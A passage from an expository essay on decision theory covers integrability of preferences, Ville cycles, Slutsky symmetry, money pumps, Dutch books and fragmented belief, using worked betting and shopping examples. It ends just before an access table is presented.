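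| Pounds on horses 1, 2, 3 | Weights | Favourite | Trade she likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 10 | 2, 2, 3 | horse 3 | move £10 from horse 1 to horse 3 |
| 10, 10, 20 | 2, 3, 2 | horse 2 | move £10 from horse 3 to horse 2 |
| 10, 20, 10 | 3, 2, 2 | horse 1 | move £10 from horse 2 to horse 1 |

She moves the money a penny at a time. At first her credence is 3/7 in horse 3 and 2/7 in horse 1, so moving a penny raises her expected winnings by 1/7 of a penny. As she takes money off horse 1, she loses confidence in horse 3, and by the last penny the gain is almost zero. Over the whole £10, the gains add up to about 71p. The other two trades look equally good to her. After all three, she has made £2.14 by her own reckoning but holds exactly what she held at the start.

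### Ville cycles

A Ville cycle is a closed path on which every small trade looks like a gain. It is named after the mathematician Jean Ville, who studied such paths in 1946. No utility function can fit one, because utility would have to rise all the way round the path and still return to its starting value. Hurwicz and Richter (1979) proved in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory* that Ville cycles are absent exactly when the exchange rates pass the test above. They preferred Ville's condition, that no such cycles exist, because it has an obvious meaning for behaviour.

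A Ville cycle consists of countless tiny trades, but it can also produce an ordinary preference cycle between a few bundles. Hosoya shows how to compare any two bundles using only the agent's exchange rates. The two bundles and the empty bundle lie on a plane, where we can always draw indifference curves. We follow the curve from the first bundle until it reaches a scaled copy of the second. If the copy is smaller than the second bundle, the agent prefers the second bundle to the first. These comparisons are complete, and they are transitive exactly when there are no Ville cycles.

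The straight path from the first bundle in the table to the second lies in the plane they share, and every step along it is a gain for the racegoer, so she prefers the second bundle to the first. By the same reasoning, she prefers the third to the second and the first to the third. When these three bundles are her only options, none of them is maximal.

### When a shifting belief looks like a taste

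Not every belief that depends on holdings causes this problem. Suppose the first racegoer's confidence in each horse rises only with his own stake on it, so that his weights are (1 + *a*·*x*₁, 1 + *a*·*x*₂, 1 + *a*·*x*₃). Every entry of the curl is zero, and the weights are the slopes of

*u* = (*x*₁ + *a*·*x*₁²/2) + (*x*₂ + *a*·*x*₂²/2) + (*x*₃ + *a*·*x*₃²/2).

This function ranks bundles as the expected utility of someone who always gives each horse a credence of 1/3 and enjoys risk would. Trades alone cannot show whether the racegoer is that person or someone who becomes more confident in a horse as he puts more money on it. A pessimist who loses confidence in whichever horse he backs, with weights of 1/(1 + *a*·*x*ᵢ), would also look like a cautious gambler with steady beliefs. Baccelli found the same kind of ambiguity between a credence and the value of a prize, but here it hides a belief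 that changes for no good reason.

Beliefs can also depend on the holdings of other horses and still pass. If backing any horse raised the second racegoer's confidence in both of the others equally, the effects within each pair would cancel. But a single one-way effect can make beliefs fail. Suppose money on horse 2 makes a gambler keener on horse 1, and nothing else affects his confidence. This was harmless in the race with two horses, but adding a third horse with a constant weight of 1 makes *g* · curl *g* equal to −*a*. The factor that turned the first two values into slopes no longer works, because it would also change the value of the third horse.

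Passing the test doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. At equal prices, the first racegoer's exchange rates match the prices when he has spread his money evenly. That is the worst way for him to spend it, because moving a pound to any horse makes him want to move another pound to it. Hosoya therefore adds a second condition, the "weak weak axiom". If an agent sees a small step from one bundle towards another as a loss, the agent must see a small step from the second towards the first as a gain. Hosoya proved that the agent stops trading at the bundles that maximise some utility function if and only if this condition holds and there are no Ville cycles.

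### From Antonelli to the strong axiom

According to Suda's *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions* (2007), Giovanni Antonelli posed and solved the problem in 1886. The economist Vilfredo Pareto returned to it a few years later, and critics have accused him of imposing a condition on two goods when none is necessary. Suda replies that Pareto was asking two different questions. In 1892, Pareto assumed that each good gives a measurable amount of extra utility, and wanted the total not to depend on the order in which a person acquires the goods. The extra utilities must then be the slopes of a total utility function, so the whole curl must be zero. He later considered utility functions that only rank bundles, and correctly stated that two goods then need no condition.

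Samuelson at first hoped to avoid the issue. His weak axiom of 1938 compares bundles two at a time, and he wrote that he "cannot see that it is really an important problem" if the axiom does not deliver everything utility theory implies. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker supplied the missing implications with the strong axiom of revealed preference, which covers chains of bundles. Suppose an agent buys a series of bundles and could each time have afforded the next one. The strong axiom requires that when it buys the last, it cannot afford the first, unless all the bundles are the same. As Beck recounts, Samuelson said in the same year that he had always wanted a theory with all the observable implications of utility theory. He now took integrability seriously, and described a consumer who violates it as "easily cheated", because a series of trades, each acceptable to the consumer, could leave them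 with less of everything.

Rose showed in 1958 that with two goods, the weak axiom implies the strong axiom. In 1960, David Gale found an example with three goods that satisfies the weak axiom but not the strong one. The shopper who bought rice, beans and lentils on successive days is another. *Transitivity of preferences*, by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, works out which budgets make this possible. Its condition compares the days' price lists, with each day's prices divided by the shopper's income that day. For three days, a cycle without a conflict between any two of them is impossible exactly when some weighted average of two price lists is at least as high as the third for every good, or at most as high for every good. That shopper had the same income each day, and each day's prices added up to 6, so one list would have to equal a weighted average of the other two. None does, so the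 cycle was possible. With two goods, the condition always holds.

### Symmetry in demand

The test applies to exchange rates, but economists more often have data on how purchases respond to prices. Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa dealt with this case in 1971. They started from a demand function, which gives the amount *x*ᵢ of each good that a consumer buys at prices *p* and income *m*. The Slutsky matrix has an entry for each pair of goods:

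*σ*ᵢⱼ = ∂*x*ᵢ/∂*p*ⱼ + *x*ⱼ · ∂*x*ᵢ/∂*m*

Entry (*i*, *j*) of the Slutsky matrix is the change in purchases of good *i* when the price of good *j* rises slightly and the consumer gets just enough extra income to afford the old bundle. If the consumer maximises utility, the matrix must be symmetric. For example, with income adjusted this way, a small rise in the price of a pound of beans must change rice purchases by as many pounds as an equal rise in the price of a pound of rice changes bean purchases.

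Border (2003), in *The "Integrability Problem"*, explains why the matrix of *σ*ᵢⱼ terms must be symmetric. Let *μ*(*p*) be the income a consumer needs at prices *p* to be as well off as before the prices changed. If the price of good *i* rises by a penny, someone who buys *x*ᵢ units needs about *x*ᵢ more pennies, so the slope of *μ* with respect to *p*ᵢ is *x*ᵢ. The slope of that slope with respect to *p*ⱼ is *σ*ᵢⱼ. Taking the slopes in the other order gives *σ*ⱼᵢ, and the order cannot matter if a single function *μ* exists, so the two terms must be equal. If the matrix is not symmetric, the compensation for two price rises depends on which comes first.

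The same equations can recover a utility function from demand. If someone always spends two fifths of their income on one good, *μ* grows in proportion to that good's price to the power 0.4, so if the price doubles, they need 32% more income. Once *μ* is known for every starting point, we choose one set of reference prices and rank bundles by the income that would make the consumer equally well off at those prices. Hurwicz and Uzawa proved that this works if the consumer spends their whole income, demand is differentiable, the matrix is symmetric and negative semidefinite, and the response of demand to income stays within fixed limits on any bounded range of positive prices. Negative semidefinite means that when several prices change together and income is adjusted to compensate, the sum of each price change times the resulting change in purchases is never positive.

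The second racegoer passes one of the two tests on the matrix but not the other. We can find her demand by looking for the bundle at which her weights are proportional to the ticket prices. When the prices are equal, the entries of her Slutsky matrix are in these proportions:

| | Ticket 1 dearer | Ticket 2 dearer | Ticket 3 dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in ticket 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Change in ticket 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
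| Change in ticket 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

She buys less of any ticket when its price rises, and the matrix is negative semidefinite, but it is not symmetric. She buys more of ticket 2 when the price of ticket 1 rises, but less of ticket 1 when the price of ticket 2 rises, and no utility maximiser would do both.

Antonelli's condition was a similar symmetry for exchange rates, and *Exterior Differential Calculus and Aggregation* derives both symmetries from one theorem. The weak axiom of revealed preference implies that the matrix is negative semidefinite, and the strong axiom implies that it is also symmetric.

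### A best bundle without a utility function

An agent whose preferences fit no utility function may still have a best bundle on every budget. Shafer (1974), in *The Nontransitive Consumer*, showed this by replacing the utility function, which scores one bundle at a time, with a function that scores pairs. The agent prefers *x* to *y* if the score *r*(*x*, *y*) is positive. Youmbi (2024), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, gives Shafer's example, which is equivalent to

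*r*(*x*, *y*) = √(*x*₂/*y*₁) − √(*y*₂/*x*₁) + ln(*x*₃/*y*₃).

The goods are rice, beans and lentils, measured in kilos. The consumer prefers (4, 4, 4) to (4, 16, 1) with a score of 0.39, (4, 16, 1) to (1, 4, 15) with a score of 0.29, and (1, 4, 15) to (4, 4, 4) with a score of 0.32. On a menu of these three bundles, none is maximal, because the consumer prefers another bundle to each one.

In a shop, however, the consumer can buy any amount of each food. If everything costs £1 a kilo and they have £21, they can afford all three bundles, but they prefer 5.25 kilos of rice, 5.25 of beans and 10.5 of lentils to every other bundle they can afford. In general, they spend equal amounts on rice and beans, and *s* times as much on lentils as on the other two combined, where *s* is the square root of the price of beans divided by the price of rice. This rule gives exactly one choice at every set of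 prices and every income, although the exchange rates fail the test for integrability.

The consumer always has a choice because they have convex preferences, which roughly means that they like mixtures. Mixing the bundles in a cycle can produce a bundle that they prefer to all of those, like the curry that the diner preferred to soup, salad and pie. Likewise, when all tickets cost the same, the superstitious racegoer prefers £13.33 on each horse to any other way of spreading her £40, including the three bundles in her cycle.

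Without convexity, there may be nothing to choose. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2022), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, describe an agent that judges cars by several criteria, each with its own group of rankings. It prefers one car to another if all the rankings in at least one group agree. Every two groups share a ranking, so the agent never prefers each of two cars to the other, but its preferences can still form a cycle of three. Aguiar and colleagues prove a counterpart of Afriat's theorem, in which purchases satisfy a version of the weak axiom exactly when an agent of this kind could have made them. Such an agent need not like mixtures, so on some budgets it may have no best bundle. (General conditions for a maximal option to exist come later.)

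*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of 50 three-way allocations per subject, points out that anyone who maximises a complete preference on each budget satisfies the weak axiom, whether or not the preference is transitive. An observer who checks only pairs of purchases can therefore miss a non-integrable agent.

### Can the agent find its best bundle?

An agent that knows only its current exchange rates may find it hard to reach a best bundle. Hosoya borrows this kind of agent from economists who wrote before the 1870s, when utility maximisation entered economics. They described a person who keeps trading until their own exchange rates match the market's. Hosoya considers the case where the rates match at exactly one bundle for each budget, and proves that if every method of making small improvements is sure to lead the agent to that bundle, its behaviour must fit a utility function.

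The racegoer's search for her best bundle can fail. When all tickets cost the same, she can make every trade in her table at market prices. If she moves money from one horse to one other at a time, she can repeat the cycle forever. Each lap leaves her no closer to the best bundle, which has £13.33 on each horse and lies in the middle of the cycle. If she always adjusted all three stakes in the direction of fastest improvement, she would spiral in and reach it. A utility maximiser could not cycle under either method, because every improvement would raise its utility.

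### How demanding is integrability?

Hosoya also shows that integrability is a very strong requirement. With three or more goods, the exchange rates without Ville cycles are "nowhere dense" among all possible exchange rates, so any set of rates without a Ville cycle has others arbitrarily close to it that have one. The superstitious racegoer's rates fail the requirement for every positive *a*, even if her superstition is too slight for her to notice.

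A tiny failure of integrability may not matter much in practice. If *a* is 0.001 instead of 0.1, she thinks she gains about 5p per lap of her cycle instead of £2.14, and any ordinary trading cost would stop her. How much an agent thinks it gains per lap is therefore more informative than whether its preferences are exactly integrable.

Small failures would also be hard to detect because people often choose differently when they face the same options twice. In *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023) consider an agent that chooses each option with a probability proportional to how strongly it prefers that option, and this strength can depend on the other options available. They require the probabilities to respond consistently to changes in the options' values. For example, making one option better must never make the agent less likely to choose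 it. The agent's choices are then indistinguishable from those of an agent with transitive preferences that deliberately randomises. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest that other evidence, such as decision times or brain imaging, might distinguish the two agents.

Karlström and Persson (2026), in *Information Geometry of Bounded Rationality*, treat a lack of integrability as a form of bounded rationality. Their agent evaluates small changes in a lottery's probabilities using a matrix that acts on the square roots of those probabilities. The symmetric part of the matrix gives the slopes of a utility function, which in the simplest case is expected utility. The remaining part makes the agent's total gain depend on the route by which it changes the lottery. They call this part "co-utility" and liken it to regret because it measures how one lottery compares with another.

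Their standard is stricter than the test for integrability. Like Pareto in 1892, they require the agent's values to equal the slopes of a utility function, whereas the test allows the values to be those slopes multiplied by any positive factor. The gambler with two horses would fail their standard, although a utility function explains all his trades. Evidence of co-utility therefore does not always mean that no utility function fits.

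## Can an agent with inconsistent beliefs be exploited?

The superstitious racegoer finished each round of trades with what she had at the start. If a bookmaker had charged her a small fee for each trade, she would have lost money every round. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with its original holdings but less money, even though it prefers to make each trade.

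### A money pump for the bettor

The bettor with incoherent credences about rain and wind is easy to exploit. When she compares her bets in pairs, she prefers Bet 1 (on rain) to Bet 2 (on no rain), Bet 2 to Bet 3 (the free ticket on wind), and Bet 3 to Bet 1. Suppose she holds Bet 1, and a bookmaker offers her three swaps at 50p each.

| Swap | Gain by her own scores | Fees so far |
|---|---|---|
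| Bet 1 for Bet 3 | £1 | £0.50 |
| Bet 3 for Bet 2 | £1 | £1.00 |
| Bet 2 for Bet 1 | £2 | £1.50 |

She thinks she has gained £4 for £1.50 in fees, but she holds Bet 1 again and is £1.50 poorer. A bookmaker who set higher fees could charge her almost £4 per cycle of trades.

The pump works only if she judges each swap without considering the later ones. Suppose she knows about all three offers, and that the bookmaker will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can then reason backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction. If she holds Bet 2, she will pay to swap it for Bet 1. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave her with Bet 1 and £1.50 in fees, while refusing it would leave her with Bet 3 and 50p in fees. She prefers Bet 3, so she makes only the first swap and pays 50p for a bet she likes better than the one she had.

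*Money pump with foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) showed that foresight is less useful against a bookmaker who keeps making offers. Suppose the bookmaker will make three offers whatever the agent replies, each time offering the bet she prefers to the one she holds. If she refuses the first offer, she can predict that she will accept the other two and finish with Bet 2. If she accepts the first, she will accept the others too and finish with Bet 1. She prefers Bet 1 to Bet 2 by £2, which is much more than the extra fee, so she accepts all three offers. She pays £1.50 in total and ends up with the bet she started with, even though she foresaw this outcome.

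Backward induction itself has critics. It requires the agent to trust that she will act rationally later, even at points she could reach only by acting irrationally now. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this worry by using problems in which backward induction always recommends a move that ends the matter. Here is one for the bettor:

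1. She can take Bet 1 for a 50p fee and stop.
2. If she declines, she can take Bet 2 with no fee and stop.
3. If she declines again, she can choose between Bet 1 and Bet 3, with no fee for either.

She would choose Bet 3 at the third stage. She prefers Bet 2 to Bet 3, so she would take Bet 2 at the second stage. Her choice at the first stage is therefore in effect between Bet 1 with a fee and Bet 2 without one, so she pays the fee. She could have had Bet 1 without the fee by declining twice.

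She could still protect herself by deciding at the start to take Bet 1 at the third stage, and then sticking to the decision. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit an agent this resolute, but defends the pump by arguing that rationality applies to one action at a time and so doesn't require resoluteness. If that is right, though, it is less clear that losing money over a whole series of actions proves anyone irrational, and Rabinowicz questions that inference too.

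### A Dutch book from the same credences

The bettor has a credence of 0.6 in rain, but only 0.2 in rain with wind and 0.2 in rain without wind. A bookmaker can exploit these credences without a preference cycle. He sells her a ticket that pays £100 if it rains, and buys two tickets from her, one that pays £100 if it rains with wind and one that pays £100 if it rains without wind.

| | Rain, windy | Rain, not windy | No rain |
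|---|---|---|---|
| She buys the ticket on rain for £60 | +40 | +40 | −60 |
| She sells the ticket on rain with wind for £20 | −80 | +20 | +20 |
| She sells the ticket on rain without wind for £20 | +20 | −80 | +20 |
| Total | −20 | −20 | −20 |

She is indifferent to each trade at these prices. If the bookmaker moves each price a penny in her favour, she will want all three trades and will lose £19.97 instead of £20.

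This is a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that an agent whose betting prices obey the laws of probability is safe from one. But the bookmaker could also reverse all three trades, giving the bettor a guaranteed £20. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and asks why the possible loss should count for more than the possible gain. He answers that agents should accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. If they do, coherent agents can also receive guaranteed gains, but only incoherent agents can face guaranteed losses.

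A more serious difficulty is that the bettor would refuse the three trades as a package, because together they obviously cost £20 and return nothing. According to this package objection, an agent who finds each of several bets acceptable is not committed to accepting them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might gladly risk $2 on either of two bets, but not $4 on both. Measuring the stakes in utility instead of money solves the bus fare problem, but the argument still depends on the assumption that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values.

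Frank Ramsey, who first mentioned the Dutch book in 1926, also pointed to a fault that involves no bookmaker. An agent whose credences break the laws of probability will choose differently depending on how someone presents the options. The bettor would pay £60 for a ticket on rain, but only £40 for two tickets that together pay the same. This describes what is wrong with her better than saying she might lose £20. Like the Dutch book argument, it assumes that she adds the values of the two tickets.

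The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz tries to avoid the assumption by imagining a second agent with the same credences, who cares only about the money from the deal in front of him. This agent takes all three trades and loses £20. Schwarz holds that there is nothing wrong with the agent's desires, so the fault must be in his beliefs. However, someone who cares only about the present deal has no reason of his own to mind the total loss.

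### Incoherent credences that are safe

Brian Hedden argued that some incoherent agents are safe from Dutch books even if they take every bet that their credences recommend. For example, Cináed might have credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain. Under Ramsey's thesis, which prices a ticket only by his credence that it wins, he would sell a £100 ticket on rain for £60 and one on no rain for £20, collecting £80 and paying out £100 whatever the weather. Under Hedden's rule, which also takes into account his credence that the ticket loses, he would charge £75 and £25 and break even.

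Under Hedden's rule, Cináed will never accept a set of bets that together lose money whether or not it rains. The scores of all the bets he accepts add up to 0.6 times his total winnings if it rains plus 0.2 times his total winnings if it doesn't. If both totals were negative, the sum would be too, so at least one bet would have a negative score and he would have refused it. Pruss (2020) gives a version of this proof for any case with two outcomes.

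Hedden's own example has three. Suppose a parcel will arrive on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and its owner has these credences:

| Proposition | Credence | Its negation | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.7 | Tuesday or Wednesday | 0 |
| Monday or Tuesday | 0.8 | Wednesday | 0 |
| Monday or Wednesday | 0.8 | Tuesday | 0 |

Any bet that loses money if the parcel comes on Monday gets a negative score, because the owner gives no weight to the case where it wins. He therefore refuses every such bet, and no set of bets he accepts can lose money on all three days. Hedden concludes that a Dutch book argument can at best show irrationality in agents whose credences in each proposition and its negation add up to 1, as the bettor's do.

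Alexander Pruss found a different escape. Level-set expectation, which adds up the steps between payoffs instead of the payoffs themselves, protects any agent whose credences are monotone, as the bettor's are. Pruss (2021), in *Avoiding Dutch Books despite inconsistent credences*, develops the method at length. The protection depends on a choice that Pruss identifies, between judging each new bet alone and judging it together with the bets the agent already holds. If the bettor judges each trade alone, level-set expectation gives the same prices as before, and she still loses £20. Suppose instead that she counts what she holds. After she has bought the ticket on rain, selling the ticket on rain with wind would leave her £60 up if it rains without wind and £40 down otherwise. The score is

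−40 + 100 × 0.2 = −20,

so she refuses. In general, such an agent starts from a score of 0 and never accepts a bet that lowers it. A certain loss always scores below 0, so she can never reach one.

The bettor can still do worse than she needed to. Pruss showed this with two choices about a coin. Her credences allow a similar example with three choices between a fixed sum and a £100 ticket.

| Fixed sum | Ticket | Ticket's value to her | She takes |
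|---|---|---|---|
| £25 | rain with wind | £20 | the £25 |
| £25 | rain without wind | £20 | the £25 |
| £55 | rain | £60 | the ticket |

She ends up with £50 and a ticket on rain. The opposite choices would have given her £55 and two tickets that together amount to a ticket on rain, so she is £5 worse off whatever the weather. Counting her earlier choices doesn't help, because adding a fixed sum to both options doesn't change which one she prefers. Pruss reports a sketch of a proof that this problem arises whenever credences fail to add up. As with the coin, she could avoid the problem by planning all her choices together.

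### Pettigrew's two replies

Richard Pettigrew offers two ways to rescue the case for coherent credences from Hedden's objection. The original argument says that incoherent agents *must* accept certain bets, that these bets together lose money for certain, and that credences are irrational if they require such choices. The first reply, the permissive Dutch book argument, replaces "must" with "may":

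1. An agent may pay any price for a bet up to its credence in winning times the stake.
2. If its credences are incoherent, some set of bets at such prices is certain to lose money.
3. Credences are irrational if they permit a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another available series.

Hedden's rule then doesn't protect Cináed from losing money. He may charge £75 and £25 for his two tickets, but he may also charge £60 and £20 and lose £20.

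The first premise is now easier to accept, because it allows that Hedden's rule is reasonable too. The third is harder, because an agent who may choose to lose money may also choose not to. Pettigrew thinks that anyone who accepts the original third premise will accept this one, because an ideally rational agent's credences would neither require nor permit a certain loss. That may be true, but falling short of this ideal is a rather mild charge against an ordinary agent.

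The second reply, the bookless argument, accepts Hedden's rule and looks for a single bad choice instead of a set of bets. Pettigrew applies it to Hedden's own example. Suppose the parcel's owner can choose between two options:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 78 | 77 | 77 |
| Option B | 74 | 74 | 75 |

A is better than B on every day. The owner scores each option by grouping the days on which it has the same payoff. A's payoff is 78 on Monday and 77 on the other days, so it scores 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6. B's payoff is 74 on Monday and Tuesday and 75 on Wednesday, so it scores 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2. The owner therefore chooses B. No bookmaker can trap him with a Dutch book, but he makes the same kind of mistake, because he chooses an option that is worse whichever day it is.

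Pettigrew gives a general recipe for constructing such choices. Suppose an agent's credences add up to *x* on one partition and to a larger number *y* on another. The first option pays slightly less than *y* in every case of the first partition, and the second option pays slightly more than *x* in every case of the second partition, with a different payoff in each case. The first option pays more whatever happens, but it scores less than *x* times *y*, while the second scores more than *x* times *y*.

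The bettor's credences add up to 1 on rain and no rain, and to 1.2 on rain, no rain with wind, and no rain without wind. Measuring payoffs in units of £10, we can offer her these:

- Option A pays £11.90 if it rains and £11.80 if it doesn't. It scores 0.6 × 11.90 + 0.4 × 11.80 = 11.86.
- Option B pays £10.10 if it rains, £10.20 if it is dry and windy, and £10.30 if it is dry and still. It scores 0.6 × 10.10 + 0.3 × 10.20 + 0.3 × 10.30 = 12.21.

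She chooses B, although A pays at least £1.50 more in any weather.

The recipe fails only for agents whose credences are coherent ones multiplied by a constant, as Cináed's might be. Pettigrew shows that they can be exploited too, using his narrower version of Ramsey's thesis, which covers bets on a proposition whose negation has a credence of 0. If all Cináed's credences are 0.8 times coherent ones, he has a credence of 0.8 in things that are certain and 0 in their negations. He should therefore be willing to sell, for just over £80, a ticket that is certain to pay £100. With this thesis added to the recipe, every incoherent agent faces some choice in which it picks an option that is certain to be worse.

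Because the mistake happens in one choice, the package objection doesn't apply and foresight doesn't help. But the argument assumes that the agent scores each option on its own partition. If the bettor scored A and B on the same partition, she would choose A. However, comparing bets in pairs on a shared partition also gave her a preference cycle, so she could still lose money in that way. She could avoid all these losses by using the four-way partition for everything, since her credences there are coherent, but she would then be ignoring her 0.6 credence in rain and betting as if it were 0.4.

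### Do such losses push capable agents towards maximising utility?

Agent foundations, a branch of AI research, studies what all capable decision-makers would have in common. A popular argument in the field has two steps. First, an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy when another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Second, capable agents will avoid such choices, so they will maximise expected utility. People often cite "coherence theorems" to support the first step.

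Critics object that none of the theorems usually cited establishes that step. Savage's theorem identifies the preferences that fit expected utility, but it doesn't show whether other preferences lead to losses. The Dutch book theorem is about losses, but it restricts only an agent's credences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, comes closest. It shows that an agent's way of responding to observations is free of this kind of waste exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is much of what the argument was supposed to prove.

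The exploitation argument is weakest as a defence of completeness. Suppose someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against her lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't settle it. She might swap the egg and dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. She would have lost a dollar, but her preferences don't force her to make both swaps. She can avoid this by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this policy never requires her to act against those preferences.

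Defenders of the theorems reply that a plain-English summary always leaves out some assumptions, and that researchers already knew about this one. They also cite a simple theorem that an agent's preferences contain no cycle if the amounts it would pay for the swaps in any loop never add up to more than zero. The critics accept this theorem, but ruling out cycles is much weaker than showing that an agent maximises expected utility. The two sides mostly agree about the mathematics and disagree about how misleading the omission was.

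The important question about inconsistent beliefs is whether they produce cycles or gaps in the agent's preferences. The concert-goer had a gap. She accepted only the preferences that every consistent pair of her beliefs supported, so she could not rank booking the £80 room against booking nothing, and the policy protects her. The bettor has a cycle, and the policy soon rules out all her options. Suppose she swaps Bet 1 for Bet 3 and then refuses Bet 2, as the policy requires, because she likes it less than Bet 1. If the bookmaker offers Bet 2 again, she may not accept it, for the same reason. But she may not keep Bet 3 either, because she likes Bet 3 less than Bet 2, which she has now turned down.

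Even when an agent is under pressure to avoid exploitation, it doesn't have to change its beliefs. The bettor could keep her credences and refuse to trade with bookmakers. The theorems also don't show how coherent an agent must be if it can tolerate small losses.

### Does the agent have a reason to change?

The bettor finishes each lap of the money pump £2.50 ahead by her own scores. Someone who tells her that she has lost £1.50 is appealing to her preference for more money, but she also preferred each swap to keeping the fee she paid for it. It isn't obvious why her preference for more money should take priority over those other preferences. However, she starts and ends the lap with Bet 1, has £1.50 less at the end, and prefers Bet 1 with more money. This comparison gives her a reason to refuse at least one swap, but it doesn't show which one she should refuse or that she should change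 any of her credences.

Pettigrew later turned against arguments of this kind in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019), partly because he thinks they defeat themselves. If the Dutch book shows that the bettor's credences are irrational, she ought to correct them before she bets, so it was never true that she ought to buy the ticket on rain for £60. Hedden's version seems to escape this objection. He takes credences to license a bet if accepting it would be rational *supposing the credences themselves were rational*, and irrational credences can meet that condition.

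Pettigrew also considers the weaker claim that each credence gives an agent only some reason to bet. Someone who believes that a car is two years old has some reason to pay £5,000 for it, and if they also believe it has done 200,000 miles, they have some reason to sell it for £500. There is nothing wrong with holding both beliefs, but acting on each separately would lose £4,500, so the sensible response is to consider them together. This is harder for a bettor with inconsistent credences, because considering them all together reveals that they conflict.

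She would have a stronger reason to change her credences if a different set served her better overall. In *A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument*, Pettigrew points out that incoherent credences might lose money against one clever bookmaker and still do well in every other decision. He compares sets of credences by how much an agent earns on average from acting on them, over all the decisions she might face. He argues that, given some assumptions about those decisions, every incoherent set has a coherent rival that earns more on average however the world turns out, and that no coherent set has such a rival.

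We can check this for the bettor. Suppose a shop offers her £100 tickets on rain, on rain with wind and on rain without wind, each at a random price between £0 and £100. She buys a ticket whenever the price is below her credence times £100. On average, she makes £58 if it rains and loses £22 if it stays dry. Now change her three credences from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 8/15, 4/15 and 4/15, so that the first equals the sum of the other two. She then makes £58.67 on average if it rains and loses £21.33 if it doesn't, so she is 67p better off on average in any weather. The result relies on Pettigrew's assumptions that each decision depends on a single proposition and that the weather doesn't affect the chance of facing it. The bettor can see the advantage of the new credences without doubting her views about rain, as long as she prefers having more money in every kind of weather.

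An incoherent agent can benefit from becoming more coherent, even if it doesn't become fully coherent. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* discusses Julia Staffel's result that such an agent can always move its credences some way towards coherence so that they become more accurate and less open to Dutch books. Konek thinks Staffel's case for reducing incoherence needs a small adjustment.

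An agent can act on such a reason only if it knows that its credences conflict. When a commenter suggested that people with inconsistent credences should reconcile them instead of calculating with them, Pruss agreed, but asked what people should do if they don't know about the inconsistency. Even an agent that knows about the conflict may be unable to fix it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who must give odds on a formula they know is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but don't know which. A credence of 1/2 exposes them to a guaranteed loss. They could avoid the loss by correctly guessing 0 or 1, but 1/2 better reflects their evidence.

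## Can the agent be treated as consistent within each situation?

An agent that cannot remove the conflicts among its beliefs may still act sensibly if it relies on only some of them at a time. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No map could fit all three beliefs, though one could fit any two, and few errands would require all three. Lewis suggested in 1982 that a mind like this has several parts, each consistent, and that different parts guide different actions. Robert Stalnaker developed the idea in 1984. Bjerring and Tang (2023) explain in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that Stalnaker's divided person can hold two stable sets of beliefs at once, without wavering between them, and that the two sets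 show up in different kinds of situation.

The concert-goer fits this description well. She turned down the hotel room because she expected to catch her train, and she turned down the offer to leave early because she expected to hear the whole concert. Each belief could be true on its own, so each part of her mind can rank her options.

### Why one set of credences is not enough

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this idea into a decision theory. In their opening example, Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem within a few seconds. Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. It is obviously reasonable for him to look at it. But coherent credences, as theorists usually apply them, give every logical truth a credence of 1, so Watson would already be certain of the answer and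 looking at the note would be a waste of effort.

We could let Watson's credences be incoherent, but we would still want some limits. If he understands the word "and", he should not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. We say an agent respects an entailment from one sentence to another if its credence in the first is no higher than its credence in the second. Ideally, Watson would have to respect the obvious entailments but could miss the others.

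Elga and Rayo show that no single set of credences can meet this demand:

1. Take a long proof in which each line obviously follows from the line before.
2. If Watson respects every obvious entailment, his credence never falls from one line to the next.
3. His credence in the last line is therefore at least as high as his credence in the first.
4. So he also respects the entailment from the first line to the last, which may be far from obvious.

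The argument depends on Watson respecting each step exactly. Suppose the proof has 21 lines, and his credence is 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the last. His credence could fall by 0.03 at each step, and nobody would call him incompetent for any one of those small drops. The argument would not apply to a rule that allowed small drops, though someone would have to say how small.

Incoherent credences also leave a theorist unsure how to describe an option. Suppose a pianist plays a key with the ring finger of her left hand, which is both the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. If her credences are incoherent, these two descriptions can give the same action different expected utilities, much as different partitions gave the bettor different scores for the same bet.

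### The access table

Elga and Rayo avoid both problems by giving the agent several sets of credences, each coherent. For example, two people might be trying to complete a six-letter crossword entry that ends in MT. Both can spell "dreamt" and would use it in a letter without hesitation, but only one fills in the answer. The other has the information needed but can't access it for this purpose. An access table lists the conditions in which an agent might have to choose, with the credences the agent can use in each. Here is part of the table for the person who is stuck, with illustrative figures.

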